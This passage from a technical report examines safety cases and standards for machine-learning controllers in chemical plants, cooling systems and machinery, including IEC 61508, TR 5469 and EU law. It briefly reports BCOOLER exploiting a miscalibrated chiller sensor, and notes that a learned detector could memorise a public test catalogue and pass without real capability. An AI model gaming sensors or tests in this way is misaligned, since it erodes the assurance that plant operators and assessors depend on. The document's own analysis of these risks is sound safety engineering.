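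Another weakness of the fallback is that returning to normal operation presumably means adjusting these two valves by hand, since conventional control had never managed them. Operators who have not done this for years will be less practised at it, and ENEOS Materials gives the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for wanting the AI. The Yokkaichi plant would therefore have to keep people trained for a job they hardly ever do, a problem that the old control logic on column C-1 would not have.

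ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. In his 2026 talk, Sakura said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

It is less clear which version of the controller produced this record. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. In its later account, however, Yokogawa says that a more stable version began operating in April 2022, after that shutdown, and that plant staff are still refining the model because they want to hold the level within 2% of its target, rather than the current 5%. Both accounts can be true if the old model would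 have kept working and the engineers replaced it anyway. A component-level case would still need the dates of each version, because the 35 failure-free days were recorded with the earlier one.

All these results come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the trade-press coverage of Sakura's talk. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the project under a programme for industrial safety. One manager from each company had also served on the committee that drew up the ministry's guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. JSR took responsibility for evaluating the safety of the AI control system. That evaluation may contain much of what a safety case needs, but neither company refers to a published version.

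### Several agents at a Saudi gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP agents there jointly control the removal of acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from raw natural gas. The process absorbs these gases in a liquid called amine, then uses steam to drive them out. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator first. It introduced them in three phases and connected them to its own control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply.

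Early results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not say what limits the agents work within or what takes over if one fails. Having several agents also makes a bottom-up argument harder, because one agent can cut the steam and another the amine flow, each within its own range, and together leave too much hydrogen sulphide in the gas leaving the unit.

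### Google's data centres

Cooling systems were an easier place to start, because a mistake usually leads to warm rooms or overheated servers rather than a ruptured vessel. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that its successor was applying the settings itself at several sites. Every five minutes, the newer system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sent the best permitted combination from the cloud to the data centre.

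Google gave the system eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions it had low confidence in. It checked the rest against limits written by the data-centre operators before sending them, and the local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits. The other safeguards were continuous monitoring for violations, constant communication between the cloud and the site, automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer during failover, conventional rules as a backup, and a human override.

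The local check would matter most in a safety case because it runs on site, uses conventional rules, and works even if the neural networks or the cloud connection fails. The confidence estimate, by contrast, comes from the same networks whose errors it should catch. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of the eight safeguards had to act.

Energy savings reportedly grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening would take the system into conditions that its earlier record does not cover.

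MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that, with the handover, staff stopped deciding whether to act on the AI's recommendations. Whether the algorithm counts as reinforcement learning is disputed, though this matters less for a safety case than the limits on the algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because it might have been predictive control, which chooses actions using a model of the process.

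### Two commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind published far more about their next trial. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live experiments with the building-equipment company Trane at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Both sites use chillers, which are refrigeration machines that cool water for circulation through the buildings. The controller, called BCOOLER, chose twelve settings every five minutes. Some of the permitted ranges at one site were:

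| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40 to 52°F (4 to 11°C) |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40 to 100°F (4 to 38°C) |
| Flow of condenser water | 700 to 5,400 US gallons a minute |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water circuit | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chillers running | 0 to 3 |

Ranges like these belong to a set of 59 constraints on what the controller may command. The software can guarantee all 59 because it never sends a command that breaks one. Another 24 constraints apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building. Nobody can guarantee those, because the readings depend on the weather, the load and the equipment.

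For the second group, BCOOLER relies on prediction. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, and ten neural networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading over the next 15 minutes. For a reading with an upper limit u, an action survives only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.6°F survives if σ is 0.3, because the sum is 44.9, but not if σ is 0.6. BCOOLER usually picks the surviving action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In one decision out of twenty, it favours an uncertain but promising action instead, in order to gather data.

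The margin σ measures how much the networks disagree, so it can be small when they all share an error. An early version of the model had such an error. Its predictions depended on the state of the plant but hardly at all on the actions. It still scored well on historical data, because the old control logic had nearly always used the same settings, so an assurance case based on average prediction error would have supported this faulty model. The engineers discovered the fault by testing the model against relationships they already knew, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when the load is low. They then made these tests the main criterion for deploying a new model, even though this meant accepting a somewhat worse average error.

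BCOOLER also learned to exploit a badly calibrated sensor. The sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER therefore set the chiller to 47°F, and the supply reached 45°F. This saved energy, but the setting is correct only if the main sensor is accurate. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, the same setting could send out water at 47°F until the model adapted. A hazard analysis of BCOOLER would have to treat routine maintenance as a possible cause of violations of the temperature limit.

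Writing the constraints was hard. The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prevented it from taking actions that the old logic took routinely, and the engineers relaxed them. In a plant with a major hazard, each relaxation would reopen part of the safety case.

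The old logic controlled the building by default. BCOOLER gained control only when an operator threw a switch, and lost it automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either company could also turn it off. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand, so it could not resume until somebody had looked at the problem. The building's own management system kept its safety checks and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment.

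Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER and the old logic day by day for three months at each site. Comparing only hours with similar weather and load, they found energy savings of about 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use complex. BCOOLER respected the sensor constraints about as often as the old logic. The energy comparison excludes the two hours after each handover, which is reasonable for measuring savings, but a safety assessor would especially want to see those hours. BCOOLER also retrained every day, so the trials covered many slightly different controllers.

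### Cooling systems in 2025 and 2026

Former Google staff have taken this work into other companies' plants. Jim Gao, who wrote the 2018 announcement with Gamble, co-founded Phaidra in 2019, according to the company's *Built on operational expertise*. Phaidra reports that its agents have controlled a chiller plant at the drug maker Merck's West Point site for two years, and that performance kept improving as the equipment aged. The data-centre company Equinix uses adaptive AI controls at several sites. Its *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports savings of 900 megawatt-hours a year at a Frankfurt data centre and says the company is considering a wider rollout.

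These accounts again come from suppliers and operators describing their own systems. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that savings from different sites are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators could achieve. The two companies' public summaries describe limits, fallbacks and failures in far less detail than Luo and colleagues do, so the best-documented safeguards are from a trial that ended years ago.

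### A layers-of-protection calculation

Conventional protection is the main safety claim in all the better-documented deployments. Yokogawa lists "same safety as conventional systems" among FKDPP's benefits, partly because FKDPP connects directly to existing control systems. Layers-of-protection analysis offers a way to examine that claim. The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, estimates how often its causes arise, and multiplies by the probability that each independent layer fails. For a column with a steam trip and relief valves, this gives

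f = d × PFD_trip × PFD_valve

where f is the accident frequency and d is again the demand rate. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe Yokkaichi or any other real column. With 0.1 demands a year, a trip PFD of 0.001 and a relief-valve PFD of 0.01,

f = 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one accident in a million years. The scenario has to be one that the trip can stop, such as a controller sending too much steam, and not the loss of cooling water on C-1.

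Now suppose the company tolerates one such accident in 100,000 years. Dividing that rate by the two PFDs gives a limit of one demand a year, ten times the original rate. A learned controller that made demands ten times as frequent would reach this limit even if the trip and the relief valves were as reliable as before.

Beyond one demand a year, the trip also leaves low-demand operation, and the multiplication stops working properly. A simple model shows why. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault λ = 0.002 times a year, and technicians test and repair it once a year. A fault then lasts half a year on average if nothing reveals it earlier, which gives the PFD of 0.001. But when demands are frequent, one of them is likely to find the fault before the technicians do. The rate of demands that meet a faulty trip is then

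h = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−d)) / d]

and multiplying h by the relief-valve PFD gives the accident frequency.

| Demands a year | Accidents per million years, by simple multiplication | Accidents per million years, by the fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |

At ten demands a year, multiplication overstates the risk more than fivefold. Almost every fault now coincides with a demand, so the risk depends mainly on how often the trip develops a fault, which is why the standard changes to a rate of dangerous failures. The more accurate figure of 18 is still above the target of 10. That figure also depends on the assumption that frequent trips do not wear out the equipment, which may be optimistic for a valve that usually stands still.

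### How a controller within its bounds can raise the risk

A controller can increase the demand rate without breaking any of its limits. Saving energy often means running closer to a limit, and a small reduction in the margin can have a large effect. If a pressure fluctuates around its average in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, and the trip point lies a distance m above the average, the rate at which the pressure reaches the trip point is proportional to

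e^(−m² / 2s²)

If m is 2.5 bar and s is 0.5 bar, raising the average pressure by 0.24 bar makes demands ten times more frequent. A limit that lets the average vary within a band half a bar wide would allow this increase, and no individual command would look unusual.

By the same formula, a learned controller that reduced the fluctuations by a tenth, to 0.45 bar, without changing the average would make demands about nineteen times rarer. However, the operator may then move the average closer to the trip point. Yokogawa describes the value of advanced process control this way, saying that smaller deviations make it possible to run closer to the limits of performance. Moving the average 0.25 bar closer to the trip point would cancel the whole safety gain. Real demands also come from equipment failures and operator mistakes, which do not follow a bell curve, so the formula covers only part of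 the demand rate.

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, raises a related concern, mainly with attackers in mind. A compromised AI could make a series of small changes, each plausible in itself, that together erode the plant's margin. Koelemij argues that no AI should be able to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard. This rule protects the two PFDs in the calculation but does not limit the demand rate, d, so the operator also has to measure it.

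The operating record at Yokkaichi could help with that. It shows that a learned controller can run part of a column through summer and winter, changes in feed and regular maintenance, all inside the range that the plant's existing protection was there to cover. It cannot show directly that accidents are as rare as one in a million years, but it could reveal a change in the demand rate, which is much higher. If demands arrived at random and their rate had risen tenfold, from 0.1 to one a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 2%, so four years without a demand would be good evidence against such an increase. A threefold increase would be harder to exclude, because the chance of seeing none would still be 30%. The original 35 days provide almost no evidence either way, because the chance of no demand was 99% at 0.1 a year and 91% at one a year.

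To use the record this way, an assessor would need the number of demands on the column's protection before and after the AI took over, but the companies have instead published figures for steam and product quality. Sakura said there were no model-related problems, which doesn't mean there were no demands. A trip during a cooling failure, for example, might not count as a model-related problem, even if the controller had been running the column closer to its limit at the time.

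## What standards and European machinery law let a learned component be credited with

Standards and product law limit how much protection an operator may claim from a learned component, according to where the component sits in the plant and how its makers developed it. Even a complete record of demands would therefore not be enough to determine the amount. A fully sound component-level case can still receive little or no credit in the plant's risk calculation.

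### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Companies that make devices for safety functions, such as the programmable controller that triggers a trip, follow IEC 61508, while companies that use those devices to protect a process plant follow IEC 61511.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI fault correction in a table of software design techniques. This means using AI to work out how to respond when something in the system has gone wrong. The table gives no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, which is easy to misread as a rule against AI. A developer may still use it at those levels after setting out the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor.

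The entry does not cover a neural network that decides when to trip a column. The rest of the software rules are hard to apply to such a network because they assume a complete written specification, which a trained network lacks. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

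### A ceiling on the ordinary control layer

Learned controllers in process plants mostly work in the basic process control system, as the one at Yokkaichi does. IEC 61511 limits what a safety case may assume about this layer as a cause of accidents and as protection against them.

An analyst who treats a control system built outside the standard as a possible cause of a hazardous event must assume that it fails dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. This minimum rate covers only failures, so it leaves out the extra demands that an optimiser can cause without failing.

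The control layer can also protect the plant, for example when a separate loop closes the steam valve before the pressure reaches the trip setting. The operator may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for such a loop. SIL 1 begins at the same factor, so a loop credited with more must be developed as a safety function. Under the 2016 edition, the operator may count at most two of these layers, or one if the control system itself caused the demand. In that case, the layer must be separate from the part that failed.

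Suppose a learned monitor on column C-1 returns control to the old logic when the pressure rises, and good tests show that it succeeds in 99 upsets out of 100. These results support a risk reduction factor of 100, but the operator may claim only ten in the column's safety case. The remaining factor of ten still saves money by making trips rarer. If the monitor runs on the same processor as the controller that caused the upset, the operator will struggle to justify even a factor of ten.

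The ceiling is crude, because a carefully built monitor gets no more credit than an average one. But it protects the plant's safety case from an overstated component case, and nobody has to look inside the network to apply it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. It includes an example of a classification scheme, which sorts AI by what people use it for and by how well existing methods can assure it. The usage levels are as follows:

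| Level | How people use the AI | May it go on learning in service? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system without making those decisions, for example as a diagnostic | No |
| B1 | Only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | No |
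| B2 | Only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | Yes |

The technology classes run from I to III. Developers can build and review class I AI under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify requirements and methods that cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One component can span several classes. For example, the numerical libraries under a neural network may be class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be class II or III.

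The class depends on the problem as well as the technique. Developers can build a transparent model and show that it meets safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output. This is much harder when the physics is too complex to model, and that complexity is often why they turned to learning.

At level D, the usual concepts of risk reduction apply to components of every class. At every other level, a class III component has no known route to acceptance, and a class II component needs what TR 5469 calls an appropriate set of requirements. Developers have to assemble that set themselves from the general concepts of functional safety and the report's later chapters on testing, monitoring and architecture. The scheme therefore helps engineers classify the problem, but it gives assessors no criterion for accepting a component.

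The rule on learning affects the upgrade that Winther and Fredriksen proposed for a plant with an independent trip. Their upgrade allows the AI to keep learning while it controls the process. TR 5469 gives an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate as its example of level C, where training has to end before use. An operator could try to argue for level D by claiming that the monitor keeps demands as rare as the trip's designers assumed. The classification would then depend on the monitor, so the operator would need safety evidence for it.

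### A trip, an optimiser and a maintenance predictor

Suppose engineers train a network to predict over-pressure in C-1 from twenty temperature and flow readings, and to cut the steam a minute before the pressure trip would. If the network serves as the column's trip, it is at level A1. It might be class II if it is small and engineers can check its behaviour against the physics of the column. If they cannot say which properties would make it safe, it is class III and the project should stop.

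The same network can fall under Level C if the ordinary pressure trip stays in place and the column meets its risk target without the network. Level C includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The operator then gets the earlier response but claims no risk reduction for it. If the operator claimed even the factor of ten that IEC 61511 might permit, it would be harder to argue that a failure of the network is not critical.

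An AI that makes no decisions can carry a surprising amount of credit. Suppose a conventional trip develops a hidden dangerous fault 0.004 times a year and technicians test it annually, which gives a PFD of 0.002, in the SIL 2 band. Now add a learned diagnostic that finds 60% of these faults at once, so that technicians can repair them immediately. The PFD falls to

0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008

which is in the SIL 3 band. The diagnostic is at level A2 and never touches the steam valve, yet the improvement from one band to the next depends entirely on it. TR 5469 accordingly advises that the evaluation of a diagnostic can change with its role, because some diagnostics are critical to safety and others only contribute a little.

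A learned set-point optimiser that can raise the demand rate on the trip is at level C, and probably class II. It gets no credit as protection. The operator has to show that demands stay within the rate the trip's designers assumed, freeze the model before it enters service, and revisit the evidence after any retraining.

A maintenance predictor might run on a separate computer, where it receives copies of vibration readings and forecasts which pump will need repair. It cannot send anything back to the control system, so it appears to be at level D, where it may keep learning and may even be class III. But if planners also use its forecasts to move the trip valve test from every year to every two years, hidden faults last twice as long and the PFD doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. The predictor then affects the safety function through the maintenance schedule, which puts it at level C. An engineer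 who checked only the network connections would not notice the change.

In each of these cases, the classification applies to a use in a particular plant. A supplier can state the level it intended, but only the operator knows what the staff do with the output.

### Rules still in draft

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Developers are to use Part 1 alongside the functional safety standard for their industry. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples.

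According to the Serbian standards institute (ISS), comments on the committee draft of Part 3, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, closed on 11 April 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed all three parts at the same stage, with a draft for final approval to come. An operator planning a project in late 2026 therefore cannot count on having the final versions.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. National committees finished voting on a draft of its software part in May 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025). The final text of the hardware part was ready for formal approval at the end of May 2026, according to *IEC 61508-2 ED3* from DPS, the Albanian standards directorate. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the 2010 edition remains current until then.

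Under a draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, the new edition would apply to class I software on its own and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. If that wording is kept, developers of class II components will have a recognised route for the first time, though they may have to wait for it because the new edition could be published before TS 22440.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, described the drafting group's direction as it met in Sydney in October 2025. He wrote to a mailing list of safety specialists that AI developers need to hear about requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept is valid (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). He thought anyone defending AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but he could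 also imagine having to explain one day why he had not used an AI that would have prevented an accident.

For now, British engineers have guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes that AI developers use different methods from those that conventional standards recommend, and concludes that engineers must make alternative safety arguments to address the difference. British enforcing authorities normally expect conformity with established standards, but an operator can argue from first principles where none exist. The guide recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains.

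The guide organises such an argument around ten "pillars of assurance":

- hazard analysis and risk assessment
- specification and architecture
- data
- machine learning
- verification, validation and assurance
- security
- algorithmic behaviour
- human factors
- maintenance and operation
- legal and ethical considerations

Every pillar applies both to the component and to the system around it. The IET wants engineers to consider how the pillars interact and how the case for the AI fits into the case for the whole system. It also extends configuration management, which means recording and controlling every change, to training data, algorithms and third-party code. The guide sets no acceptance threshold, and the IET warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

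### Machinery sold in the European Union

European law adds a licensing step for some components. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers assemblies with powered moving parts, which in a chemical plant means compressors, conveyors and robots but not the distillation column. An operator who alters a machine so substantially that it needs new protective measures can be treated in law as its manufacturer.

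Manufacturers may assess many machines themselves, but for the product types in Part A of Annex I of the regulation, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in.

Specialists disagree about what "self-evolving" means. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) applies the term only to systems that keep learning after sale. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) considers it ambiguous, since it could also describe software that evolved during training and has not changed since. On the narrower reading, the law provides a dedicated route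 for components that the example scheme in TR 5469 would exclude, because that scheme does not allow learning in service inside a safety function.

A frozen network may still need assessment by a notified body. Part B of the annex includes protective devices that detect people, and their manufacturers can avoid outside assessment only by following a harmonised standard, which the EU has recognised as a way to meet the legal requirements. Wolny and colleagues consider a camera system that uses AI to detect people near a machine. Its manufacturer needs a notified body as long as no harmonised standard covers the system, but could avoid that assessment once one exists, even though the system's risk has not changed.

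Where outside assessment is compulsory, the manufacturer has a choice of routes:

| Route | What the notified body examines |
|---|---|
| Type examination, followed by the manufacturer's own production control | A sample product and its documentation |
| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality management system |
| Unit verification | The individual product that the manufacturer intends to sell |

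Type examination suits a learned component poorly if each copy keeps learning in its own plant, because the examined sample soon stops representing the others. Full quality assurance seems more suitable for a product that its maker retrains often, but it shifts the assessor's attention from the network to the process that produced it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a regulated product and the product needs third-party assessment. Its makers must then meet requirements for risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Locherer and colleagues describe a combined procedure in which the machinery assessment comes first and the AI Act adds to it. The notified body may ask for the training data, the model and further evidence, and can require retraining if the results are inadequate. The procedure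 ends with one declaration of conformity and one CE mark.

Their account and that of Wolny and colleagues describe the AI Act as passed in 2024. The Digital Omnibus, which amends it, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own safety legislation, which included machinery in the 2024 text. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without those duties for at least its first eighteen months. A manufacturer should check the combined procedure against the amended text before planning around it.

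### Assurance arguments for the notified body

Neither law requires a safety case. Locherer et al. and Wolny et al. both propose one as the means of assessment, though their reasons differ somewhat.

Locherer and colleagues start from the difficulty a notified body has in testing learned components. An established test might require a sensor to detect a black cylinder, which works for a conventional sensor because its response to the cylinder indicates how it will respond to a leg. A learned detector could memorise the cylinder and the rest of a published test catalogue, and pass without being able to recognise people.

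Their remedy is an "efficient assurance argument", adapted from work on conventional software. It should let the assessor judge whether the risk is tolerable without retesting the complete system. The argument needs precise claims that turn a safety requirement into a measurable property of the learned model. Its reasoning must be rigorous, and an outsider must be able to validate the models and assumptions it uses. It also depends on a development process built around the argument, with qualified tools and reusable evidence.

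After the sale, safety performance indicators show whether each claim in the safety argument still holds. For a person detector, the manufacturer might set a threshold of five successive frames in which the camera misses someone. Crossing it would trigger an investigation and perhaps an update. Locherer and colleagues also suggest that certification authorities could build their own secret test datasets or follow a project closely while it is under way. The proposal is conceptual. It matches the features of such an argument to the text of the two laws but does not test them on a product.

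Wolny and colleagues, who include staff of two German federal agencies, are concerned that the formal requests for harmonised standards do not specify how detailed the standards must be, and that nobody has explained why meeting all the requirements of both laws should imply that a machine is safe. A safety case would supply that explanation, but machinery makers rarely write one, and Wolny and colleagues know of no detailed example for AI in machinery. Even a manufacturer that follows the available guidance cannot be sure that a notified body will accept its safety case.

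The papers differ on how an assessor should read the argument. Locherer and colleagues want the assessor to examine claims and evidence in isolation, which would make the review quick. Wolny and colleagues report a problem that researchers met with AMLAS, a widely used method for writing such arguments. A claim that the system is "sufficiently" safe is split into claims that the training data are sufficiently good and the model sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how the model uses them, so an assessor cannot settle either claim alone. If this problem is common, an argument described as efficient will take longer to assess than that term implies.

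Locherer and colleagues write that TR 5469 already requires a safety case, while Wolny and colleagues write that it does not consider safety cases. Wolny and colleagues are right on the formal point, because a technical report cannot set requirements.

They propose developing one reference example in public, where anyone could challenge its arguments and suggest alternatives. They also favour introducing products in stages, starting with a few machines under human supervision and relaxing the supervision as field data confirm the assumptions. Rasmus Adler, one of the group, wrote a related article with Michael Kläs in 2022 for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation. It recommended that regulators concentrate on the claims near the top of an argument, because detailed requirements lower down may have no place in a valid argument for a particular product. Adler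 and Kläs's own scheme combines a demonstration that the maker has reduced risk as far as practicable with separate, quantitative evidence that the result is good enough.

### What the assessor of a component can see

A notified body that examines a learned person detector can inspect the training data, the model, the test results, and the maker's working methods and description of the intended use. It cannot visit every site where customers will install the product, and some of the quantities that determine whether a machine is safe exist only at those sites.

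Take a camera that stops a robot arm when somebody approaches. Machinery designers commonly work out the distance at which the system must detect a person as

S = K × (t_c + t_m)

where K is walking speed, which they usually take as 1.6 metres a second, t_c is the time the camera system needs to respond and t_m is the time the robot needs to stop. The assessor can confirm that t_c is 0.2 seconds. If the robot stops in 0.3 seconds, the camera must detect people at 0.8 metres. If it carries a heavier load or has a worn brake and needs 0.8 seconds, the distance doubles to 1.6 metres. The same certified camera is then safe on one robot and too late on another.

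The assessor also cannot judge how often people will enter the area. A detector that misses one person in a thousand might be acceptable in a cell that technicians enter once a year, but it would miss someone more than three times a year in a cell that people enter ten times a day. The assessor cannot tell whether staff will hang a coat over the camera, or whether the camera shares a power supply with the only other safeguard.

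Functional safety has an established way of handling such unknowns. Under IEC 61508, the supplier of a device provides a safety manual that states the conditions under which the claims for the device hold. The integrator, the company that builds the device into a plant or machine, has to show that the installation meets each condition. The conditions for a conventional pressure switch concern factors such as temperature, supply voltage and test interval, which an engineer can check with ordinary instruments.

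A manual for the camera would also need to state conditions on lighting, mounting height and clothing, and the assumption that scenes at the customer's site resemble the training data. An integrator has no way to measure that resemblance and may not have access to the data. Indicators monitored in service can help, but Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that customers would need the infrastructure to support them, and that this may not always be possible or desirable.

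Component certification still has commercial advantages. One assessment serves every customer, a machine builder without expertise in machine learning can buy the certified component, and the CE mark lets its manufacturer sell it across the EU. Locherer and colleagues expect large companies to recover the cost of qualified tools and reusable evidence over many products, while smaller ones may struggle to afford them. The savings are largest when the manual's conditions are few and easy to check. If an integrator has to collect new images, repeat the tests and analyse shared failures at each site, they still do most of the work of a plant-specific safety case.

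Updates make the division of labour harder to maintain. The secretary of the international committee for industrial automation standards points out in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) that developers often cannot patch one part of a learned system and may have to retrain the whole model. If the camera fails to recognise people in one factory's reflective clothing, its maker may fix the fault by retraining, but the new version may behave differently everywhere else. Every other customer would then have to check the manual's conditions again, even if the old version had given them no trouble.

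## A component-level case for learned perception in a driverless factory vehicle

A safety manual can list the conditions that a learned detector needs, but somebody still has to argue that the detector is good enough under those conditions. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany have outlined such an argument for a driverless vehicle that carries material in a factory. A learned component estimates whether a nearby person has noticed the vehicle and is giving way. If it wrongly indicates that they are, the vehicle may drive on and hit them.

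### Why a guard is not enough

Automated guided vehicles already work in many factories without relying on AI for safety. Typically, a laser scanner stops the vehicle when anything enters a zone in front of it. The zone has to cover the distance the vehicle needs to stop and the distance a person could walk towards it in that time:

L = v·t + v²/2a + K·(t + v/a)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t its reaction time, a its deceleration and K the person's walking speed. If the vehicle travels at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the zone is 3.3 metres long. These figures are illustrative, but a vehicle with such a zone would stop for nearly everyone it met in a narrow aisle. Slowing to 0.3 metres a second shrinks the zone to 0.9 metres but makes every trip take five times as long.

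Forklift drivers avoid this problem by watching people. They adjust their speed and distance according to how a person is moving and whether that person makes eye contact or waves the truck through. The Fraunhofer group wants its vehicle to do this cautiously, passing someone inside the 3.3 metres only if the learned component classifies the person as giving way. A scanner with a shorter zone could still soften an impact but not always prevent one, so the vehicle's safety depends partly on whether that classification is correct.

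*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) sets two conditions for relying on a learned model in this way. The developer must first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then reduce the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. On the factory vehicle, the second condition would probably mean keeping the short-zone scanner and passing people slowly. The argument turns to the model itself only after these two steps.

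### Two criteria for "sufficiently safe"

In the slides for *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) word the top claim as "The data-driven component (DDC) is sufficiently safe". They support it with two claims based on different criteria for accepting risk. The first is that the risk from the component is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the second is that the component meets a numerical target. For the vehicle, the component may detect a right-of-way signal that nobody gave in at most one of N cases, but they do not give a value for N.

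Neither criterion is enough alone. The Fraunhofer group mentions a state-of-the-art algorithm that gets about one stop sign in 200 wrong. Developers may not be able to improve on that at a reasonable cost, but a self-driving car that used the algorithm would regularly fail to give way. A developer who only had to meet a target could stop there, even if a further improvement were cheap.

The target can come from several principles. Minimum endogenous mortality allows a new technical system to add very little to people's existing risk of death, so the permitted failure rates are very low. Another principle requires the system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, but there may be no comparable technical system. Positive risk balance compares the vehicle with the human-driven forklifts now in use. This usually gives a more achievable target, but it requires knowing how often drivers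 misread pedestrians. Accident records would not show this, because most misreadings end without an accident.

Functional safety standards set no probability target for software, because its failures are systematic. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a learned component needs such a target because some faults will almost certainly remain. Developers can estimate how often the component will receive an input that triggers one of these faults, with the randomness coming from the people and scenes the vehicle encounters.

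The two claims draw on different phases of the component's life:

| Phase | Support for the ALARP claim | Support for the numerical target |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the requirements and constraints for the later phases | Defines the critical failure, its permitted rate and the scope of use |
| Construction | Developers keep improving the model until further effort brings little benefit | None |
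| Analysis | Trial results show where the model can still improve | None |
| Testing | None | Unseen, representative data give a failure rate at a stated level of confidence |
| Operation | The vehicle flags uncertain judgements and collects data for improvements | Monitoring shows whether the vehicle has left the scope of the tests |

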